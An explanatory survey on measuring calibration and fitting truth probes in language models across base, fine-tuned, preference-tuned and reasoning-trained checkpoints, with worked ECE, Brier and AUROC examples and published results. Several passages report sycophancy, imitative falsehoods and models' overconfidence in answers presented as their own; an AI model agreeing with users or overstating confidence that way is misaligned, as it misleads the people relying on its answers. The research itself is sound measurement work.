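# Truth probes and calibration in base, preference-tuned and reasoning-trained language models

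## What is compared: training stages, confidence and truth probes

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers turn it into a chat assistant or a reasoning model by training it in several stages, and some publish a saved copy, or checkpoint, from each stage. To compare these checkpoints, researchers measure how often a model's answers are right at a given level of confidence, such as a probability of 0.9. They also fit truth probes, which are small classifiers that predict from the network's internal activity whether a statement is true.

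Both methods need an answer key, which people write. If a probe sorts thousands of statements about cities and chemical elements almost without error, it may be tracking whether the statements are true, or it may be tracking their assertability, meaning whether people would make, accept or approve them in the setting at hand. For statements about cities, truth and assertability nearly always go together, so a high score doesn't show which one the probe tracks. The same doubt applies to confidence scores. Comparing training stages helps somewhat to separate them, since each stage rewards something different.

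### What each stage rewards

Pretraining comes first and produces the base model, which is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes a base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The calculation is the same for a false sentence from a forum as for a true one from an encyclopedia.

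Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a set of test questions, around misconceptions. They use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the training text, so that the training objective favors it. One of their examples is the claim that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) suggest that training can produce internal representations related to truth even when the output repeats a human error, because truth is a useful feature for many tasks. This possibility is the main reason to probe for truth.

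Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text. Developers train the network to imitate example responses to instructions. According to *WildTrace* (2026), the main purpose is to make the network follow instructions in the desired format and style. If the people who write the examples check their facts, the responses will be mostly true, but training still rewards the network for matching them. Some reasoning models learn to write long reasoning this way, by imitating another model's reasoning.

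Preference training rewards a response for being the one a judge would pick. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays out the standard recipe, the SFT model generates several responses, people rank them, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict the preferred one. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and works straight from pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

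loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives to the whole response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly a given shift in probability affects the loss. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Truth affects the loss only by influencing which response the judge prefers, so training favors a false response that the judge prefers as much as a true one.

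Who judges the responses also matters. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labelers among the limits of RLHF. Often no person is involved, so "what people approve" is only a loose description of the training signal. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the preference data for Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, into 125,000 pairs built by a heuristic, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs of multi-turn conversations.

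The remaining stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, for example by matching a number or running tests. A common algorithm for it, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of responses to one question and compares their rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the group mean is 0.25. The two right attempts score 0.75 above the mean and become more likely, while the six wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no learning signal. Of all the rewards, this one is closest to truth, but it covers a narrow range of questions. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RLVR as still "largely confined to formal settings". RLVR also rewards agreement with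 a stored answer or a test suite, which is not quite the same as truth, and it does not check whether the intermediate reasoning is true.

### Later models inherit from earlier ones

These stages usually come in sequence. Olmo 3 and the similarly open Tülu 3 both go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Comparing a base model with a finished reasoning model therefore mixes three changes, the last of which is small next to the training before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, while the final reinforcement learning stage of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 105,000 prompts. Many recipes also keep the model close to the checkpoint it started from with a KL penalty, which grows as the output probabilities of the two diverge.

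The stage labels do not separate the kinds of training cleanly. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of base training, so even their "base" model has seen some of what the later stages teach. Their reinforcement learning stage includes prompts whose answers no program can check. The models also do not follow a single sequence of stages. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Olmo 3 chat model starts from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning model, and the reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty. A separate set of variants, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which makes it useful for studying the effect of checked rewards without a preference stage in between.

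*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view that the later training stages add little knowledge and mainly teach format and style. If that view is right, a feature that tracks truth in the base model should still be there after the last stage, and so should a feature that tracks assertability. Finding the same feature at two stages therefore shows that it survived, but not which of the two it tracks.

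### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer. Researchers take it from the model's token probabilities, estimate it by sampling repeatedly, or ask the model for it. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, and discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

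ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) · | accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ |, summed over the bins k, where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

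In an example with ten answers, four of the five given with confidence 0.9 are right, as are two of the five given with confidence 0.6. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in the first bin and 0.2 in the second, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the squared errors sum to 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 in the 0.9 bin and 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 in the 0.6 bin. The total is 2.25, or 0.225 per answer. For AUROC, the six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

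Now keep the same ten answers and change only the two confidence levels.

| Confidence of the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

If 60% of a model's answers are right and it gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is why *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) warns that a zero ECE "is not necessarily good". Gross overconfidence, shown in the bottom row, doesn't change AUROC because the ranking of the answers stays the same. A training stage can therefore badly damage calibration without losing any information about which answers are right, and a paper that reports only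 ECE or only AUROC can easily mislead.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration in Context* (2026) splits such a score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall share of correct answers. In the ten-answer example, the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225.

Differences in convention can make scores from different papers misleading to compare. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that Brier's original definition sums over all outcomes, which doubles the score for a right-or-wrong question, so 0.225 becomes 0.45. ECE depends on the bins, sometimes drastically, as *Calibrate* (2022) points out. Suppose four of the five answers at 0.6 had been right instead of two. With two bins, one for each confidence level, ECE is still 0.15. With all ten answers in one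 bin, the overconfidence at 0.9 partly cancels the underconfidence at 0.6, and ECE is 0.05. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, while other papers use bins of equal width.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who thinks an event has probability p can do no better, on average, than to report p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score passes the strict test, as a line of algebra shows. If the event has probability p and the forecaster reports x, the expected score is

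p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

and only x = p brings the last term to zero. Log loss, −log of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper too. ECE is not a proper scoring rule at all: the forecaster who says 0.6 every time gets a perfect zero while throwing away everything that distinguishes one answer from another. Plain right-or-wrong scoring falls in between. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly so, because it registers only which side of one half a forecast lies on.

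Pretraining uses log loss, which pushes the base model's probabilities toward the real frequencies of continuations, so in principle a base model should be calibrated with respect to text. DPO also uses a log loss, but it scores predictions of which of two responses a judge prefers, so it doesn't push the resulting probabilities toward the share of answers that are right.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pushes a model's answer probabilities away from calibration. Suppose that, given the evidence available to the model, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and the model outputs A with probability q and B otherwise. Expected log loss on the right answer is lowest at q = 0.7. If RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. The reward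 doesn't favor keeping q at 0.7 unless developers add a term that scores confidence.

### Hidden states and probes

A probe reads a model's internal computation rather than its answer. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through several dozen layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, only the hidden state at the last word of "The earth is round" can reflect the whole sentence. Truth probes therefore usually read a hidden state at or near the end of a statement.

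To fit a probe, researchers run labeled true and false statements through the model, record one hidden state h for each, and train a classifier on those vectors alone. The language model itself does not change. A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and the logistic function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. With a toy hidden state of (2, 1), weights of (1, −0.5) and b = 0, the sum is 1.5 and the output 0.82. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but the operation is the same: the weights pick out a direction in the space of hidden states, the truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies. (There are several recipes for computing it, and they can give different directions.)

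The label a probe is trained to predict determines whether it is a truth probe or a correctness probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, restrict "truth" to factual statements. Under their definition, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false, while "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer to such a question is right, and it may well pick up something else, such as how hard the question is. Yes-or-no probes also have no category for statements that are neither true nor false, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to add one.

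In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) caution against treating the probe's 0.82 as the model's own degree of belief, because training penalizes the probe for bad probabilities, a penalty the language model never faces. They compare the probe to a forecaster who does very well by reversing the stock market tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they are hardly the uncle's beliefs. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they hold that a pattern of activity represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern, and the pattern can get the property wrong. High accuracy on a test set is evidence only of the first condition.

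### Truth and assertability

The sentence "A common sign of dyslexia is seeing letters backwards" is false, but Medical Xpress (2017) reports that 76% of the public rate it as true, along with 59% of educators and 50% of people who have completed neuroscience courses. Its truth value is fixed, but its assertability depends on the audience, because most people would let it pass in conversation and a specialist in reading disorders would not.

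The example also shows that a model can be well calibrated and still be wrong about the facts. A model that perfectly predicted the public's replies would give "true" a probability of 0.76. It would be perfectly calibrated as a forecaster of what people say, but wrong about dyslexia.

A statement can also be true but not assertable. "It is raining, but I don't believe it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. This is Moore's paradox, the subject of *Assertion and Belief* (2026). Philosophers disagree about how far truth governs assertion. Some hold that a speaker may assert only what they know, while Michael Dummett, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, held that what counts as warrant depends on convention and personal strategy. Experiments with people have not settled the matter. *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017)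 found that truth was the strongest predictor of whether an assertion should be made, but Kneer and Marsili's review of the evidence, *The truth about assertion and retraction*, concludes that people do not expect speakers to make only true assertions. For probing, it matters only that truth and assertability usually, but not always, coincide.

Prominent papers on probing and confidence acknowledge the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit the usual datasets as well as truth does, including "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "true and commonly believed". Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that probes may capture the overlap between accepted beliefs and objective facts, since pretraining largely imitates human text. In *Truth-value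 judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) mention that probes might instead track what a person in the text would believe. The problem also affects confidence scores. Kadavath and colleagues describe some of their own methods as asking about "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)".

When a dataset labels a popular error as true, a probe that tracks popular belief scores better on that item than one that tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses" in a widely used dataset of scientific facts, although the sentence is not unambiguously true.

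The hypotheses make different predictions for a sentence like the one about dyslexia, as long as the training text contained enough information for the model to learn that the sentence is false.

| Stage | If the feature tracks truth | If the feature tracks assertability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A low score, whatever kind of text surrounds the sentence | A high score, and higher in a parenting forum than in a journal |
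| SFT model | Still low, even if the model's answers change | A shift toward what the demonstrators would write |
| Preference-tuned model | Still low, even if judges like the falsehood | A shift toward what the judges approve |
| Reasoning-trained model | Still low; true and false may separate better on checked problems | Little change outside the checked problems; on those, scores follow the answer key, mistakes included |

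A feature that tracks truth can still give a misconception a high score if the model has learned the misconception as fact, so one such score is weak evidence that the feature tracks assertability instead. The evidence is stronger if the same model rejects the statement in another setting, or if the score changes when only the audience changes. The direct test is to collect many statements that are true but not accepted, or accepted but false, and check whether the scores follow truth or acceptance.

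Reasoning training has the reward closest to truth, but its results are hard to interpret. On an arithmetic problem, the true answer, the answer the checker accepts and the answer people would approve are nearly always the same. Both hypotheses therefore predict that a feature will improve on such problems, so an improvement is not evidence for one over the other.

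## Choosing the models, the prompts and the measure of confidence

To attribute a difference in calibration to a training stage, a researcher needs two checkpoints that differ only in that stage and must question both in the same way. This is hard because developers rarely change one thing at a time, and a prompt that suits a chat model may not suit a base model.

### Matched checkpoints

The simplest design compares a matched pair of models, a base model and the finished chat model that the same developer made from it. The chat model is usually labeled "Instruct", as with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The two share their pretraining, so a difference in confidence is unlikely to come from one having been trained on more text about the subject. To separate the effects of the later training stages, researchers use open releases that include a checkpoint from each stage. *Answering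 in the User's Variety* (2026) lists many of these releases and records the exact version of each, in case a developer later changes the files under the same name.

| Release | Checkpoints in order |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 7B | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR (Instruct) |
| OLMo 3 7B, reasoning | Base, Think-SFT, Think-DPO, Think |
| OLMo 3 7B, chat | Base, Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO, Instruct |
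| OLMo 3 7B, RL-Zero | Base, RL |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B base, SFT, DPO |

In the OLMo 3 chat line, the base model goes through two rounds of imitation training to become Instruct-SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the first round used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, and the second used about 2.2 million examples from broader sources.

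According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2 follows the Tülu 3 recipe, so finding the same result in both models is weaker confirmation than finding it in two models trained independently. In this recipe, GPT-4o scores each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the highest average becomes the preferred one. A less truthful response can therefore be preferred. On a five-point scale, a response that scores 2 for truthfulness and 5 on the other three criteria averages 4.25, which beats a response that scores 5 for truthfulness, 3 for helpfulness and 4 on the other two, for an average of 4.

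Adjacent checkpoints differ in training data as well as training method, so the comparison is observational even with every checkpoint available, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions about OLMo 2. Intermediate checkpoints still help show when an improvement appeared. On that paper's recall task, OLMo 2 7B failed 194 times in 400 as a base model, 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. A researcher with only the first and last checkpoints could easily have credited reinforcement learning with an improvement that came almost entirely with SFT.

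Two checkpoints may also differ in confidence partly because they give different answers to the same question. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the base model compute the probability of the exact text that the chat model wrote, so that only the confidence differs. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, OLMo 2 7B Instruct's own probabilities had an ECE of 0.212, while the base model's probabilities for the same answers had an ECE of 0.027.

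### What papers mean by "base"

In many papers on reinforcement learning, "base" means the checkpoint where the experiment started, which is often already a chat model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses "base (post-DPO) model" for a Tülu checkpoint trained with SFT and DPO.

The label "base" can mislead readers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares "Base", SFT and GRPO versions of Qwen3, but its discussion implies that "Base" is an instruction-tuned model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the 4-billion-parameter "Base" had an ECE of 0.21, and about 99% of its sampled answers had a final-token probability above 0.99. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense,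 2026) tested the pretrained Qwen3 4B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found an ECE of 0.043. The tests differ, and the first model reasons before it answers, but a reader who took both for base models would conclude that base models can be either well calibrated or very overconfident.

Some studies start from a checkpoint that has already had the kind of training being tested. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data, starting each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but notes that Qwen3 models have already had GRPO as their last training step. Its "SFT model" is therefore a reinforcement-trained model with SFT on top. This setup is good for testing whether SFT can repair calibration, but it does not show how a model with only SFT behaves. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also starts one of its reinforcement learning runs from a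 chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Other base models besides OLMo 3's may also have seen the kind of text used in later training stages. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that the Llama and Mistral base models were trained on other models' outputs. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related problem with Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, whose benchmark scores can rise even when the training rewards are random. This should happen only if the base model has seen material close to the test. The book also reports that UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, overlaps with TruthfulQA, so a model tuned on UltraFeedback may score better on TruthfulQA because it has seen the questions, without becoming more truthful.

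### Four measures of confidence

**Token probability** is the measure that takes the least computation. It needs one pass through the model and access to the output probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability of the chosen letter, either raw or divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.30, the other three letters 0.10 together, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. Its confidence in B is 0.30 in the raw version and 0.75 in the divided version. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed both versions for five chat models in 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the ECE differed by 0.149 on average. The choice also matters for base models, because pretraining doesn't teach them that a bare letter must come next.

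For free-text answers, researchers must also choose whether to average the token probabilities or multiply them. If an answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9 but the product is 0.66. Tan and colleagues use the average. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, add up log probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and warn that the result depends on the length of the answer. With a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer token is nearly useless as a measure of confidence, since the preceding reasoning has usually determined the answer.

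**P(True)**, which Kadavath and colleagues used, is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when it is given a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Measuring it requires access to output probabilities and a model that can assess an answer when asked. A base model only predicts how a text containing such a question would continue.

The calibration of P(True) varies between base models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in MMLU questions separately, P(True) had an ECE of 0.027 in the Llama 3.1 70B base model and 0.191 in the 8B one. The Gemma 3 4B base model had the lowest ECE, 0.021, but its confidence carries almost no information. Because one option in four is right, assigning 0.25 to every option gives an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma's Brier score is 0.188, whereas the Llama 70B model's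 is 0.099.

**Sampled confidence** works without output probabilities. The researcher asks the same question many times and counts how often the same answer comes back, so 12 matching answers out of 16 give a confidence of 0.75. This takes many times the computation of asking once, and it needs a rule or a second model to decide which answers mean the same thing. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much the samples vary. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a temperature of 0.6 for every OLMo 3 checkpoint, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature throughout makes the comparison cleaner but may not suit the base model. A base model may also continue past its answer and start a new question, so the researcher has to decide where the answer ends.

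Later training makes samples more alike. In the same study of OLMo 3, the average distance in meaning between samples fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the reasoning model and 0.11 in the chat model. When the samples hardly vary, sampled confidence is close to 1 even where the answer is wrong. Rewording the question can bring some of the variation back. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) spread six samples over six paraphrases instead of drawing all six from one wording, and the resulting uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better. This is an improvement in discrimination, since they measure it by AUROC, although they call it calibration.

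**Verbalized confidence** needs only text, so it works with closed commercial models. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, for example, uses a prompt that requests a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed format and gives 0.83 as an example. The method depends heavily on the model following instructions. A base model may write something else or copy the number in the example. Chat models can fail too. Under one wording of the question, Karmakar and Chatterjee could read a number from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B Instruct's replies on a sentiment test. If researchers drop unreadable replies without reporting how many, they may be scoring two checkpoints on different sets of questions.

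The choice of measure can even reverse the result. Tan and colleagues report these ECE values for OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA:

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Calibration gets worse at each stage when judged by token probability, but better when judged by either of the other measures. Tan and colleagues link the erratic verbalized scores to how well each checkpoint follows instructions. Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers vary in meaning. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 does not make it an estimate of the chance of being right, so its ECE partly reflects the rescaling.

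### The chat template experiment

A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. Researchers usually give a chat model its template and a base model plain text, so the two differ in both training and prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of training and prompt using six matched pairs of base and instruct models from three families. They tested each base model with plain text, and each instruct model with both the same plain text and its template. They measured confidence as the token probability of the answer letter and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) using ten bins of equal width.

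| ECE on MMLU | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning added 0.131 to ECE and the template added a further 0.027, so tuning accounts for about five sixths of the increase. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and by 1.1 more with the template. Much of the average increase in ECE comes from the small Gemma and Qwen models. In Llama 3.1 8B, tuning and the template contributed almost equally (0.051 and 0.049), and in Llama 3.1 70B the template contributed more (0.029 against 0.022).

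Gemma 3 4B Instruct is an extreme case. With the template, it answered 58% of the questions correctly, so even complete certainty about every answer would produce an ECE of only about 0.42, which is what the table shows. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but the model's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that at 58% accuracy, so these figures seem to cover only the chosen answer.)

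The small differences in the table deserve little weight. Fifteen of the paper's 18 accuracy figures are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of about 285 questions. With a sample that size, the standard error of an accuracy of 70% is nearly 3 points. The large effects of tuning far exceed this, but Qwen3 4B's change of 0.002 with the template is too small to count as a finding.

The design also omits the base model with a chat template, so it cannot show whether the template would harm calibration without the tuning. And it groups all the later training stages together as "tuning".

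When the models were asked for their confidence directly, through P(True), percentages or verbal labels from "very low" to "very high", every base model still had a lower ECE than its instruct version, with or without the template. The template had mixed effects. With P(True), for example, it reduced ECE in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.280 to 0.233. Percentages were poor at every stage. Only two of their 18 Brier scores were better than the 0.1875 a forecaster would get by always saying 25%, and both were from Llama 3.1 70B.

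### The same answer from the user or from the model

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that chat models are overconfident in answers that appear to be their own. They put the same answer in either the user's message or the model's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the average estimate was when the answer was in the model's message.

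| Measure | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 |
| Verbal label | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 |

The effect ranges from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages to 0.461 for Qwen3 30B with verbal labels. It also appears in grade-school math problems, in TruthfulQA and in MMLU questions without answer options. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would shift confidence in the opposite direction.

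In the main test, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so most of the model's "own" answers were ones it would not have chosen. The test measures the effect of the message's label and partly that of the wording, because the percentage prompt uses "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

An answer is just as true in the user's message as in the model's, so this part of the confidence cannot be tracking truth. It depends on who seems to be speaking, as assertability can. The paper recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, and this does reduce ECE. But the shift in confidence was largely independent of whether the answer was right, and the paper reports no AUROC. ECE may have fallen mostly because confidence had been too high overall and this lowered it.

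### How bad choices show up in the results

Accuracy is the first thing to check, because some evaluation mistakes push it below chance and make ECE an invalid measure of the model's calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five chat models to reason before answering a four-option science test, and average accuracy was 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Their scoring program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. When they had the models add a single letter after the same reasoning, accuracy was 81%. Ganesh and colleagues measured zero accuracy for a small reasoning model because their limit of 20 tokens cut it off before it reached an answer.

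Prompt layout can do similar damage that is harder to notice. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the sentence to be classified, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points across five models and two datasets. If a researcher uses different layouts for a base model and a chat model, an effect of the layout can look like an effect of training.

| Bad choice | How it shows in the results |
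|---|---|
| A chat model labeled "base" | The "base" probabilities are already close to 1, and further training seems to do little harm |
| A prompt the base model can't use | Accuracy is far below published scores, and little probability falls on the valid answers |
| A template for one model only | The gap between the models changes when the chat model gets plain text |
| Raw letter probabilities | The model looks underconfident until the researcher divides by the total for all the letters |
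| Unreadable confidence left out | The number of scored answers differs between checkpoints |
| Samples that hardly vary | Sampled confidence is near 1 for right and wrong answers alike |

When two papers disagree about the same pair of models, the measure of confidence is a likely cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that ECE in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.066 in the base model to 0.167 in the instruct model with its template. Ganesh and colleagues found that it fell from 0.396 to 0.329. In their test, the model wrote out one of 60 labels for a voice command, and they measured confidence as the probability of the whole written answer. Across their eight pairs of models, the instruct model was worse calibrated in five and better in three. Each paper tested one kind of question with its own definition of confidence, so neither result shows how tuning changes the calibration of Llama 3.1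 8B in general.

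## Measuring calibration in base models

Comparisons between training stages usually start from a base model, so they depend on how well calibrated that model was. Much of the work on base-model calibration builds on Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the models were well calibrated on many kinds of question when the questions were in the right format.

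### Lettered options and single answers

The format that worked best labels the options (A), (B), (C), and the probability the model assigns to each letter is treated as its confidence in that option. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, the largest models were well calibrated. ECE nearly always fell as the models grew, and fell further with five worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across tasks, so a model could be bad at a task and still have suitably low confidence.

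Calibration was worse in BIG-bench's default format, which does not label answers with letters, so the model must write out the whole answer. This is probably because the probability of one answer is divided among wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Calibration also worsened when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Twenty worked examples did not help. A model can choose among ordinary options by comparing them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge each one separately.

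The models judged single answers better when the question asked about one answer directly. Given either the correct option or a random wrong one, and asked whether it was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging an answer the model had sampled itself was harder. Without worked examples from the test, the probability it gave that such an answer was true, called P(True), tended to stay near 0.5, and for arithmetic it was above 0.5 for almost every answer, right or wrong. A model's own samples are answers it already rates as likely, so it has less basis for telling right ones from wrong ones. Models of every size were better at separating right from wrong answers in samples from smaller models.

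Adding worked examples improved the calibration of P(True) more than its AUROC. Part of the calibration gain may come from showing the model how often the proposed answers are right, which would correct its average confidence without helping it rank the answers.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", the probability of answering a question correctly before any answer is proposed. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know", so a prediction of two thirds minimized log loss. They fine-tuned the whole network along with a new output for the prediction. P(IK) is similar to the correctness probe, but it shows what a model can learn to predict, whereas a probe uses hidden states that its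 own training leaves unchanged.

The table gives AUROC and Brier scores for the largest model. The first four rows are the training tasks, so neither version had trained on the grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing word in a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
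| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Discrimination transferred to new tasks better than calibration did. The trivia-only version ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score there was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On the story task, it gave nearly every question a low probability, so its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

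A predictor like this might only measure how hard a question is for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only model A got right. The predictions therefore contain some information about the particular model, but the difference is only about six percentage points.

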